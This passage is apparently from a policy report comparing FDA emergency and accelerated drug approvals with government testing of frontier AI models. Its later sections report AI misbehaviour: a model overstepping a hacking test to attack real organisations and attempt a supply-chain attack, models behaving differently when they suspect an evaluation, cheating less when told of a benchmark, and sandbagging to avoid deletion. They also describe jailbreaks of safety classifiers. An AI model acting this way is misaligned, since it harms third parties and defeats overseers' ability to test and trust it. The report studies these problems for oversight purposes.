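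In 2004 Congress added an exception for emergencies, section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (2021), the health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency authorisations, based on a formal finding such as a public health emergency that threatens national security or a heightened risk of a biological attack. The FDA's guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities*, addressed pandemic influenza before COVID-19.

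The FDA can then authorise a product for a serious disease if no adequate approved alternative is available. It must find that the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks, and that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective". It considers trial data "if available". Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) contrast this with ordinary approval, citing the agency's guidance that "may be effective" requires less evidence.

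When the FDA authorises an unapproved product, it must set conditions, as far as the emergency allows. These include telling doctors and patients that the authorisation is for emergency use and what the known risks are, and requiring side effects to be reported. The FDA may also limit who distributes the product and require data on how well it works. The authorisation lasts until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it, which it may do once the product no longer meets the criteria. The FDA publishes each decision, with reasons, in the Federal Register.

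The section thus has most of what a standing emergency power should have, but it provides no appeal. It leaves these decisions to "agency discretion", which means courts can almost never review them. The "may be effective" standard is so low that a laboratory result and a small study can meet it. Congress settled the trigger and the steps in advance, but left officials to decide during the emergency how much evidence was enough.

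### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised two old malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and the closely related chloroquine, for COVID-19. An FDA memo (2020) lists the grounds for the decision. The drugs acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement compared with an unspecified control group. In a French study, the amount of virus fell faster over six days in 20 treated patients than in a non-randomised comparison group. China and South Korea were already recommending the drugs, and doctors knew their side effects well.

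President Trump said on 19 March that hydroxychloroquine could be "a game changer", and two days later called for its use "IMMEDIATELY". An August 2022 report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis described emails to White House officials from the television presenters Laura Ingraham and Mehmet Oz. Democrats led the subcommittee, as Local 10's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022) notes. The report's language is partisan, but its main findings rest on officials' emails and on testimony from Stephen Hahn, then head of the FDA.

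The government's biomedical research authority, then under Rick Bright, made the formal request. Bright said afterwards that he had resisted supplying the drug on demand and insisted on limiting it to hospital patients under a doctor's care. Jordan (2020), a Republican congressman, replied that Bright had requested the authorisation himself and pushed for "quick and serious consideration" of chloroquine. Both accounts can be true, since an official who expects to lose an argument may ask for the narrowest version of what the other side wants. The authorisation did cover only hospital patients who could not join a trial. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints, the health department moved Bright to a non-supervisory job after he disclosed his concerns, and later settled with him.

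The answer on hydroxychloroquine came from RECOVERY, a British trial in which Oxford researchers tested several treatments at once by assigning hospital patients to them at random. Within 28 days, 25.7% of the 1,542 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died, against 23.5% of the 3,132 on usual care. The difference could have been chance, but the investigators concluded that the data ruled out any meaningful reduction in deaths. They announced this on 5 June, and the FDA revoked its authorisation of the drug ten days later, 79 days after granting it.

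The FDA's pharmacologists had meanwhile re-examined the laboratory studies the agency had relied on in March and found that people had misread them. At the authorised dose, too little of the drug would reach the lungs in a form that could act on the virus, and a large enough dose would be toxic. A slower review in March might have caught the error.

Officials also learned very little from the patients who took the drug, although the FDA had made hospitals responsible for reporting what happened to them. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of treatment, and the government had received reports on 1,763 patients. Many of those courses probably never reached a patient, but even a larger number of reports would have been of little use without a comparison group. The RECOVERY trial had one, and it settled the question with fewer than 5,000 people.

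The authorisation probably caused less direct harm than this record suggests. Most of the nearly 2,000% rise in prescriptions in March came before the FDA acted, and doctors could prescribe hydroxychloroquine without the authorisation because it was already approved for other diseases.

The revocation also held, although Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, and Steven Hatfill, a doctor working for him, spent the summer trying to reverse it. Hatfill drafted a new request, had a Detroit hospital system submit it, and told his contact there never to mention the White House together with his name. The FDA refused the request in August. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee that Navarro's pressure had been inappropriate, and recalled Navarro insisting that the drug met "the statutory standard". The standard was low, but it gave Hahn grounds to refuse once there were trial results.

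### Antibody tests

The emergency rules initially slowed the response to Covid-19. After the health secretary's declaration in early February 2020, hospital laboratories needed FDA authorisation to use their own tests. The government's test kits were faulty, but laboratories that could have tested patients had to wait for authorisation while the virus spread. On 29 February the FDA let them begin testing before they applied.

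The agency then went much further with antibody tests, which detect signs of past infection in the blood. From 16 March a company could sell one without authorisation if it told the FDA that it had checked the test and stated on the label that the agency had not. Governors and employers wanted a way to tell who could safely go back to work, and the FDA had just taken heavy criticism for being slow. No single official seems to have forced the change through.

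By late April more than 100 such tests were on sale, and independent laboratories were finding that some worked badly. On 4 May the FDA gave commercial sellers ten working days to apply for authorisation and published minimum accuracy requirements. A test had to detect at least 90% of past infections and give a negative result for at least 95% of people who had never been infected. The agency then began publishing lists of tests that companies should stop distributing.

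Even a test that met those figures could mislead. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 have had the virus. The test finds 45 of them but also wrongly flags about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the positive results are false. A test that correctly gives negative results to only 85% of uninfected people would produce about 143 false positives. In the spring of 2020, anyone who took a positive result as proof of immunity could easily have been wrong and could not have known how likely that was.

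Two FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, conceded in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the March policy had been flawed. The episode is useful for comparison because one agency handled the same kind of product in two ways within two months. Some of the improvement would have happened anyway as buyers read the independent evaluations, but the published figures gave the FDA grounds to remove a test without arguing each case from scratch.

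### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and it carries their antibodies. Doctors had used it against other infections, and it was fairly safe. Hahn said the FDA had struggled to interest universities in randomised trials, so in April it set up a programme with the Mayo Clinic to give plasma to patients and record what happened. By August more than 70,000 people had received it, but there was still no group without plasma to compare them with.

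The FDA was preparing to authorise plasma in the second week of August when Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, and others objected that the evidence was too weak. The agency paused to analyse more samples. Trump reportedly wanted a decision by Friday 21 August, before the Republican convention opened the following Monday, and said that after that "it doesn't matter". When Friday passed without a decision, Trump accused the FDA on Twitter of stalling until after the election. The FDA authorised plasma on Sunday 23 August.

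FDA scientists did have a new result by then. Among patients under 80 who were not on ventilators and got plasma within three days of diagnosis, survival at seven days was 35% better with antibody-rich plasma than with plasma containing few antibodies. At the White House that evening, Hahn said this meant that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 sick people. But the figure was a relative reduction in deaths, so if 10 in 100 patients would otherwise have died, it would mean three or four lives saved. The analysis also did not compare plasma with no plasma. Hahn apologised the next day, without clearing the apology with the administration.

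In the RECOVERY trial, which reported in January 2021, nearly 6,000 randomly chosen patients received plasma. The death rate was 24% both among them and among the patients who did not receive it. But in a small Argentine trial, older people who got antibody-rich plasma within three days of their first symptoms were about half as likely to become severely ill. The FDA had authorised plasma mainly for people already in hospital, for whom it did little. Over the following year the agency narrowed the authorisation, first to antibody-rich plasma and then to patients with weakened immune systems.

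### The vaccines

In the summer of 2020, the FDA decided to tell vaccine makers in advance what an emergency application must contain. In its draft guidance, it asked them to follow trial volunteers for a median of at least two months after their last dose. That would cover the six weeks or so in which serious reactions to vaccines usually appear, and would also show whether protection faded quickly. By the time the draft reached the White House in September, it was clear that no company could meet the requirement before the election on 3 November.

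Trump's chief of staff Mark Meadows and others objected to the 60-day requirement. Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it. Hahn refused to change it, arguing that journalists would report any change and people would trust the vaccine less. On 29 September Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccines, warned that the uncertainty was doing more harm than a decision either way would. A week later the agency put the two-month requirement into briefing papers for its outside advisers and published them without asking permission. Meadows called that day to say the formal guidance was approved.

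Pfizer and its partner BioNTech announced on 9 November 2020 that their Covid-19 vaccine worked. In a trial of about 44,000 people, 162 of those who got the placebo fell ill with Covid-19, against 8 of those who got the vaccine. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the two months of safety data the FDA required. The FDA's advisers met in public on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour, and the agency authorised the vaccine the next day. Newspapers reported that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, had told Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, to authorise it that day or resign, which Hahn disputed.

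The follow-up rule seems to have delayed Pfizer's application by about 11 days after the company had its result. Britain reviewed data as they arrived and authorised the same vaccine on 2 December. By then, COVID-19 was killing well over a thousand Americans a day. Only a few million doses were ready, which limits how many deaths an earlier start could have prevented, but they were going to health workers and nursing homes, where they would do the most good.

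Two months of follow-up could not reveal every side effect. Doctors recognised a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, only in the spring of 2021. In April the FDA paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of an unusual clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses. The side-effect reports that section 564 requires revealed this risk, which no trial would have been big enough to find.

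### Did published criteria and outside advisers help?

The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, convalescent plasma and the Covid-19 vaccines under the same statute, so the statute cannot explain why the vaccines turned out better. Published criteria and outside advisers might explain it, since the FDA used both for the vaccines and neither for the two treatments. But the vaccines also had trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, and Pfizer's vaccine was exceptionally good. If the FDA had authorised it in early November with less follow-up, it would have worked just as well.

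The vaccine criteria fixed the amount of evidence required before anyone knew the result. White House officials could delay the guidance, but they could not quietly weaken it once people knew what it contained. Plasma had no preset threshold, so the argument was about whether the data in hand were good enough, and it took place in the week before a party convention. The two-month requirement would have mattered far more if the vaccine had been mediocre.

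The advisers probably affected how the public saw the decision more than the decision itself. Their meeting required the FDA to publish its analysis and answer questions in public, which mattered a lot when many people suspected that the vaccine was politically motivated. The agency does not have to follow its advisers' recommendations, and in 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after 10 of 11 advisers had voted that the evidence was insufficient.

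The vaccine guidance is also evidence against the objection that nobody can write standards for AI fast enough. The FDA wrote the guidance in a few months, during the emergency, because it could foresee the decision it would have to make. Officials can likewise foresee the decision they will face on the next AI model.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Regulators also hurry when there is no emergency. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees, and the agency promises to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline, currently ten months for ordinary drugs and six for priority ones. The law was itself a bargain, in which Congress and the companies got faster reviews in exchange for money to pay staff. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

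In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of how the FDA's review deadlines affected the safety of drugs approved from 1993 onwards. Of the drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label. The figure for drugs approved at any other time was 3%.

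The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that an FDA official, Douglas Throckmorton, added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In July Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected result as 15% of 88 last-minute drugs, compared with 5% of 226 others.

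Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. These numbers are so small that reclassifying a few drugs changes the result a lot, and the correction cut the ratio from nearly 5 down to 3. The 88 drugs are only 28% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". The two sides may have counted deadlines differently for drugs that the FDA sent back for more work.

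Difficulty seems unlikely to explain the difference between last-minute drugs and the comparison group. Difficult drugs may take reviewers all the time they have, but the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, and those were presumably at least as difficult.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first showed that the deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour. After the six-month deadline was introduced, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Approvals had not clustered this way in earlier decades.

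Carpenter and colleagues then examined 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For last-minute approvals, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Advisory committee data suggested to them that the damage came at the end of the review, when staff should have been working out doses, warnings and labels.

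The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, who had answered the first study, also disputed this one. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reran the analysis on a data set they had cleaned, added factors they thought Carpenter had left out, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. They had an institutional interest in that answer, but their earlier objection about errors in the data had been right.

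Newer evidence comes from unwritten deadlines. Cohen and colleagues found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. American approvals also bunched before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones before the Lunar New Year. Drugs approved in these rushes drew more reports of serious side effects, including deaths, although they were no more novel than other drugs and companies had not timed their applications to match. Such reports are noisy data because widely used drugs attract more of them. Still, there is no obvious reason why drugs approved just before Thanksgiving would differ chemically from others.

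Together, these studies make it likely that hurried reviews miss safety problems, but the size of the effect is uncertain. They count against standing procedure as well as bargaining, because a published deadline can also cause a rush. The 30-day window for AI models might do this, as might the FDA's newest priority vouchers, which come with a promised decision in one or two months and are sometimes tied to drug-price deals. Slow reviews also miss safety problems. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* followed 560 new drugs for a median of 12 years and found that the FDA later took safety action on 130 of them.

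Faster approval may still be worthwhile even if rushed drugs cause more harm. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed approvals lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but could not measure what patients gained from getting drugs sooner. They point out that if regulators are generally too cautious, looser review in December could do more good than harm. In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues compared the benefits and harms of the law that created the deadlines. They estimated that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The estimated benefit depends heavily on how much good the average new drug is assumed to do, but even a third of it would roughly match the highest estimate of harm.

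### AIDS activists and accelerated approval

People with AIDS argued against delays in drug approval in the 1980s, when the disease killed most patients within a couple of years of diagnosis. When a trial of the drug AZT was stopped ahead of schedule in 1986, 19 patients on the placebo had died and one on AZT. The FDA approved AZT in under four months, but its reviews of other drugs were slow, and in October 1988 more than a thousand ACT UP protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters.

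Besides publicity, the protesters had bargaining power because researchers needed volunteers. Patients who could get a drug only by joining a trial were sharing their pills, taking other treatments in secret, or dropping out if they suspected they had the placebo. Activists who had taught themselves the science offered cooperation in return for access. By 1989 Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, was backing their plan for a "parallel track", which would give experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial. In 1991 the FDA approved a second drug, ddI, before anyone knew whether it helped patients live longer. It did so largely because ddI raised their counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys.

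The FDA turned this practice into a general rule. It published a proposal in April 1992, took comments, and issued the final version that December. The process took eight months, about as long as Mark and Scher's estimate for an important rule. For a serious disease with no good treatment, the agency could now approve a drug on a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood count or a shrinking tumour, if the endpoint was "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company then had to run a confirmatory trial, and if the trial failed, the FDA could withdraw the drug through a faster procedure. People with cancer who had never protested could now benefit from a practice that another group of patients had won by pressure.

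Some activists soon had doubts about their own victory. In 1993 a large European trial found that giving AZT early raised CD4 counts without helping people live longer. The next year the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to approve saquinavir until a bigger trial could show what it did, and other activists attacked the group for it. The new drugs then proved extremely effective in combination. The FDA approved one of them, indinavir, in 42 days in 1996, and American AIDS deaths fell by almost half from 1996 to 1997. AIDS had been killing about 4,000 Americans a month in 1995, so each month of delay for a treatment that would halve the toll could mean something like 2,000 more deaths.

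Cancer drugs have since made up most accelerated approvals. The best of them, such as the leukaemia drug Gleevec in 2001, turned a fatal disease into one that most patients survive for many years. But a 2024 study by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff of 46 cancer uses that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017 found that, after more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that 20 of them helped patients live longer or better. The FDA had nonetheless converted 29 to full approval, in some cases based on another surrogate.

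In 2022 the health department's inspector general counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 of which had a trial past its planned completion date. Withdrawing a drug was also slow, even when its trial failed. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth, but in 2019 a trial of about 1,700 women showed that it did not work. The manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

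Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, companies must report on progress every six months, and the agency has a simpler procedure for withdrawing a drug when a company fails to carry out the trial. Starting the trial first will hold up some good drugs, especially those from small companies or for rare diseases, but trials are harder to complete once a drug is on sale. Patients then have little reason to join a trial in which they might not get the drug, and the company has little reason to hurry towards a result that could force it off the market.

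## What a negotiated review can find out about a model

Testers of AI models combine several kinds of assessment. They have no single trial like the one that led the FDA to withdraw its authorization of hydroxychloroquine, which compared deaths in two groups of patients. In a negotiated review, testers can carry out only the assessments for which officials have obtained the access and time.

### Four kinds of assessment

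Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do without restrictions. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common hacking test, testers hide a piece of data in a simulated network and tell the model to retrieve it. Testers need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, because a refusal would conceal the ability they want to measure. They also repeat each task, since a model may fail once and succeed the next time. The testing is mostly automated, so 30 days should be enough for tests that already exist. New tests take longer because experts have to write tasks that resemble real attacks.

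Safeguard testers take the model as the public would get it and try to make it do things it is supposed to refuse. A narrow jailbreak works for one harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. Another 40-fold increase would turn five hours into 200, or five weeks of full-time work for one person.

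A team could fit that into 30 days, but a team that finds nothing cannot tell whether a longer search would have found something. Anthropic said that before Fable 5's launch, its own staff, private firms and testers from the US and British governments spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers found a narrow jailbreak within three days of the launch.

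In an alignment test, testers might give a model a goal that it could reach faster by breaking a rule, then read the record of its actions and reasoning. Ideally they also examine the model's internal workings, which usually requires the developer's help. Reading the records is slow. After a model misbehaved during a British hacking test in July 2026, investigators published their full analysis 80 days after the first public report.

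A security inspection examines the developer more than the model. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards, making earlier tests of them irrelevant. An inspector has to see the company's networks, staff procedures and access records, which early access to the model does not reveal. The June order provides for early access and tests of hacking ability, but not for this kind of inspection.

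In 30 days, a well-prepared team can measure the dangerous abilities it already has tests for and find the easier ways around the safeguards. It will probably learn much less about how the model behaves when it works alone for hours.

### The testers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has done most of the known American work. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from its parent institute, NIST, reports that developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed. Under the agreements, staff from other agencies can join the tests, and some of the work can take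 place in classified settings. CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased.

The public soon stopped hearing about the results. On 9 June, the day Fable 5 went on sale, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the new order into effect. The story, which Gizmodo relayed in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. Three weeks later the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released the senator's letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible.

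The centre was still not publishing in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute was filling in. The report calls the centre "tiny" and mentions departures, but gives no staff numbers.

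Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of the White House's own offices. Some critics fear that officials could alter or soften the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre money and influence, and both could happen. White House offices also negotiate with the companies, so testers may now be reporting to people who have already taken a position on the model.

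The National Security Agency, whose director decides which models count as covered, has become the other main American tester. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that in August the agency's deputy director described its part in the voluntary programme but did not say which companies had joined. The agency knows a great deal about how foreign governments attack computer networks, but outsiders know very little about how it tests models.

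The UK AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, works much more openly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. The institute is a research organisation, not a regulator. It tests models before and after release and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It took part in the safeguard testing of Fable 5 before launch, so an American official deciding whether to withdraw the model could have consulted at least one foreign government's testers. There is no public account of whether anyone did.

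### The tests behind the decisions of June and July

Most of what outsiders know about the test that led to Fable's withdrawal comes from Anthropic. Amazon's researchers asked the model to read some software and fix any flaws, a request that got past the safeguards. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a reporter who had covered the dispute told PBS that officials worried about prompts that could defeat the protections against both cyberattacks and bioweapons. The reporter added that few specifics were known.

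For comparison, Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models on the market. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the demonstration attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. This is good evidence that the Amazon findings gave attackers nothing new, although Anthropic was testing its own product. The test also doesn't rule out that the same technique, used on different software, would have produced something only Fable could do.

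Anthropic also explained why a successful jailbreak might be harmless. Fable's classifiers, the smaller systems that screen requests, deliberately block many requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and it had made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Someone who gets past a classifier may therefore unlock only requests within the margin, which other models answer freely. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique unlocked only requests of this kind.

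Anthropic says its new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but a persistent attacker could still get through. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded and each was independent of the others, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the risk is lower, because Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days and looks for people who keep trying, and because it expects the answers that slip through to be too vague to help. The figure also covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block the other techniques that later testers will try.

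The government's own testers at CAISI examined the safeguards before and after the repair. Their public reports are on hold, so the available account of their opinion is Anthropic's, which calls both versions extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards that Commerce had treated as grounds for a withdrawal. In that case, Commerce either gave more weight to something else, such as who might use the model, or acted before its own testers had reported.

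Even less is known about GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one responsible for cyber security and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to hold back a full release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses and hardening the system. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the White House cleared the launch after "technical testing and discussions" with OpenAI executives. Officials have not published the results or said whether OpenAI changed anything because of them.

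### Results without a pass mark

Anthropic and the government could agree on what Fable had done and still disagree about whether it should be on sale. Anthropic confirmed that the technique worked. Fable had therefore failed under a rule that a safeguard must never let through a request it is meant to block, but it had passed under a rule that a model must not give attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. Nobody had chosen between these rules beforehand, so more testing could not have settled the disagreement.

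The Foundation for American Innovation made the same complaint on 26 June, writing that "nobody", including the administration, knew what a company would have to do before officials felt comfortable with a broad release. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" (PYMNTS, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*, 2026). He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so never hired the experts they needed. Such criticism is predictable from a former official of the other party, and CAISI did have experts. But they had been measuring models for nearly two years, and no one had decided which measurements should stop a release.

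A pass mark could combine several scores. Officials could turn Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks into one by stating which combinations justify a delay and which justify a withdrawal. They would sometimes set the mark in the wrong place, as the FDA might have with its two-month rule for vaccines, but a company would at least know which tests to run before meeting with officials.

### Risks outside the negotiation

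In a crisis, testers also focus on whatever caused it. Hacking dominated the talks of June 2026, and the threshold in the June order measures only hacking ability. CAISI's agreements cover more than hacking, and some work on other dangers has continued. In October, Scale AI published a test, developed with CAISI, of how useful models are for dangerous chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But a company negotiating to get its product back will fix the problems officials are asking about, and that work will occupy its best engineers.

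In July a test by the UK institute found a different problem. The institute gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with the hacking safeguards switched off and internet access switched on, the conditions a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one run it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people use.

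Commerce had cleared Mythos 5 by the end of June, at first only for listed organisations. The list was a sensible way to reduce the risk of diversion, but it could not stop a model from attacking outsiders while carrying out a trusted customer's instructions. CAISI may have looked for such behaviour in June, but nothing in the terms that Commerce and Anthropic made public suggests that this affected the decision.

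The incident also showed that testing can be dangerous. The institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations in August, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could not resume most of its work until around 1 October, after it had tightened internet access and arranged to monitor tests as they ran. During those two months, a government would have had trouble getting a quick British opinion on a model's most dangerous hacking abilities. To get fast answers in the next crisis, officials will need secure facilities built before it starts.

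### Models that suspect a test

Alignment tests depend on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use, and models increasingly recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites the UK institute's 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who relied on such remarks to spot suspect results would therefore have had much less warning.

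Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and a small experiment suggests that it can. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's November model, Fable 5.2, a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and its author calls it very tentative.

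Anthropic's own measurements of the companion model, Mythos 5.2, suggest something similar. The company used tools that read a model's internal states, and judged that in 43% of audit transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. An official reading the audit would know that the result was unreliable, but not whether to treat the model as safer or more dangerous than it looked.

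The British incident shows why the direction is hard to guess. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, so its belief that it was in a test seems to have gone along with worse behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation. The model gave invalid justifications for thinking the targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the investigators asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

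Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning says that nothing is real. This is reasonable because a model that misjudges what is real in a test may also do so in real use. But the rule covers only failed tests, and testers have no equally simple rule for deciding how much to trust a pass from a model that recognises tests.

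A licensing agency would face this problem as much as officials bargaining in a crisis would. It affects some assessments more than others. A person trying to trick Fable's classifiers sees roughly what an attacker would see, whatever the model suspects. A capability test gives the wrong result if the model deliberately underperforms, as IAPS reports a model did in an experiment where it faced deletion for scoring well. The problem is worst for alignment tests, so officials would do well to treat a clean result before release as provisional and keep monitoring the model in use, which they can arrange by contract or by rule.

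### The case for secret tests and crisis access

There are good reasons for the strict secrecy around the American tests. Tillipman, who wants civilians to run the process, still agrees that the questions should stay confidential so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. Some of the tests may also draw on what the NSA knows about unfixed flaws or foreign attackers. A public body working only from published research could easily miss the most important threat.

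Officials could publish what a review covers and the threshold for passing while keeping the test questions secret, as examination boards do. Tillipman proposes a public method and standard, accredited outside assessors who apply them, and a confidential annex for classified threats. Civilian offices can also keep test material secret. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced a platform in July that grades models on data nobody else has.

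Crisis bargaining also arguably brought better access than voluntary talks had, through the promises Anthropic made at the end of June. The computing power Anthropic offered is valuable to CAISI, which has $10 million a year, because running a large model through thousands of long tasks is expensive. But CAISI had been getting unreleased models with their safeguards removed long before June, without any crisis. It mainly lacked money, which Congress could have supplied at any time, and permission to publish, which the administration had just taken away.

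### What the Accord's auditors could add

The outside auditors promised under the Accord could follow a company's work all year, inspect its security, and check that the model on sale is the version testers examined. They could also compare the company's claims about its own tests with the full results, including results from tests it left out of its public report.

How much reviewers find will depend on the terms of their review. Researchers at METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say its comments did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only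 a company's report can find weak arguments in it but would struggle to find a test result the company had left out. METR expects different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced fuller access for independent evaluators.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify. If an auditor reported only to the company's board, everyone else would still have to rely on that faith. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies did under the Accord, so it was unclear whether government testers would see the auditors' findings.

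## Whether negotiated promises are kept: the evidence from telecoms

The first auditor's report under the Accord is still some way off, and Anthropic made its promises to the Commerce Department only in June 2026, so it is too early to tell how well either set of commitments will be kept. US security agencies have been collecting similar promises from foreign-owned telephone and cable companies since the early 2000s. Britain made a deal with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei in 2010 and published a report on it almost every year. Both countries had time to see what happened after the agreements were made.

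### The Global Crossing agreement of 2003

A company needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry calls and data between the United States and other countries, or to bring an undersea cable ashore. When a foreign investor owns a large part of the applicant, the FCC asks the security agencies for their views. Lawyers from the FBI and the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments handled these requests and became known as Team Telecom. They could not refuse a licence. But *Agreements with private companies protect U.S. access to cables' data for surveillance* (Timberg and Nakashima, 2013) reported that the FCC would hold up its approval for months while they negotiated. An applicant therefore had to satisfy Team Telecom first.

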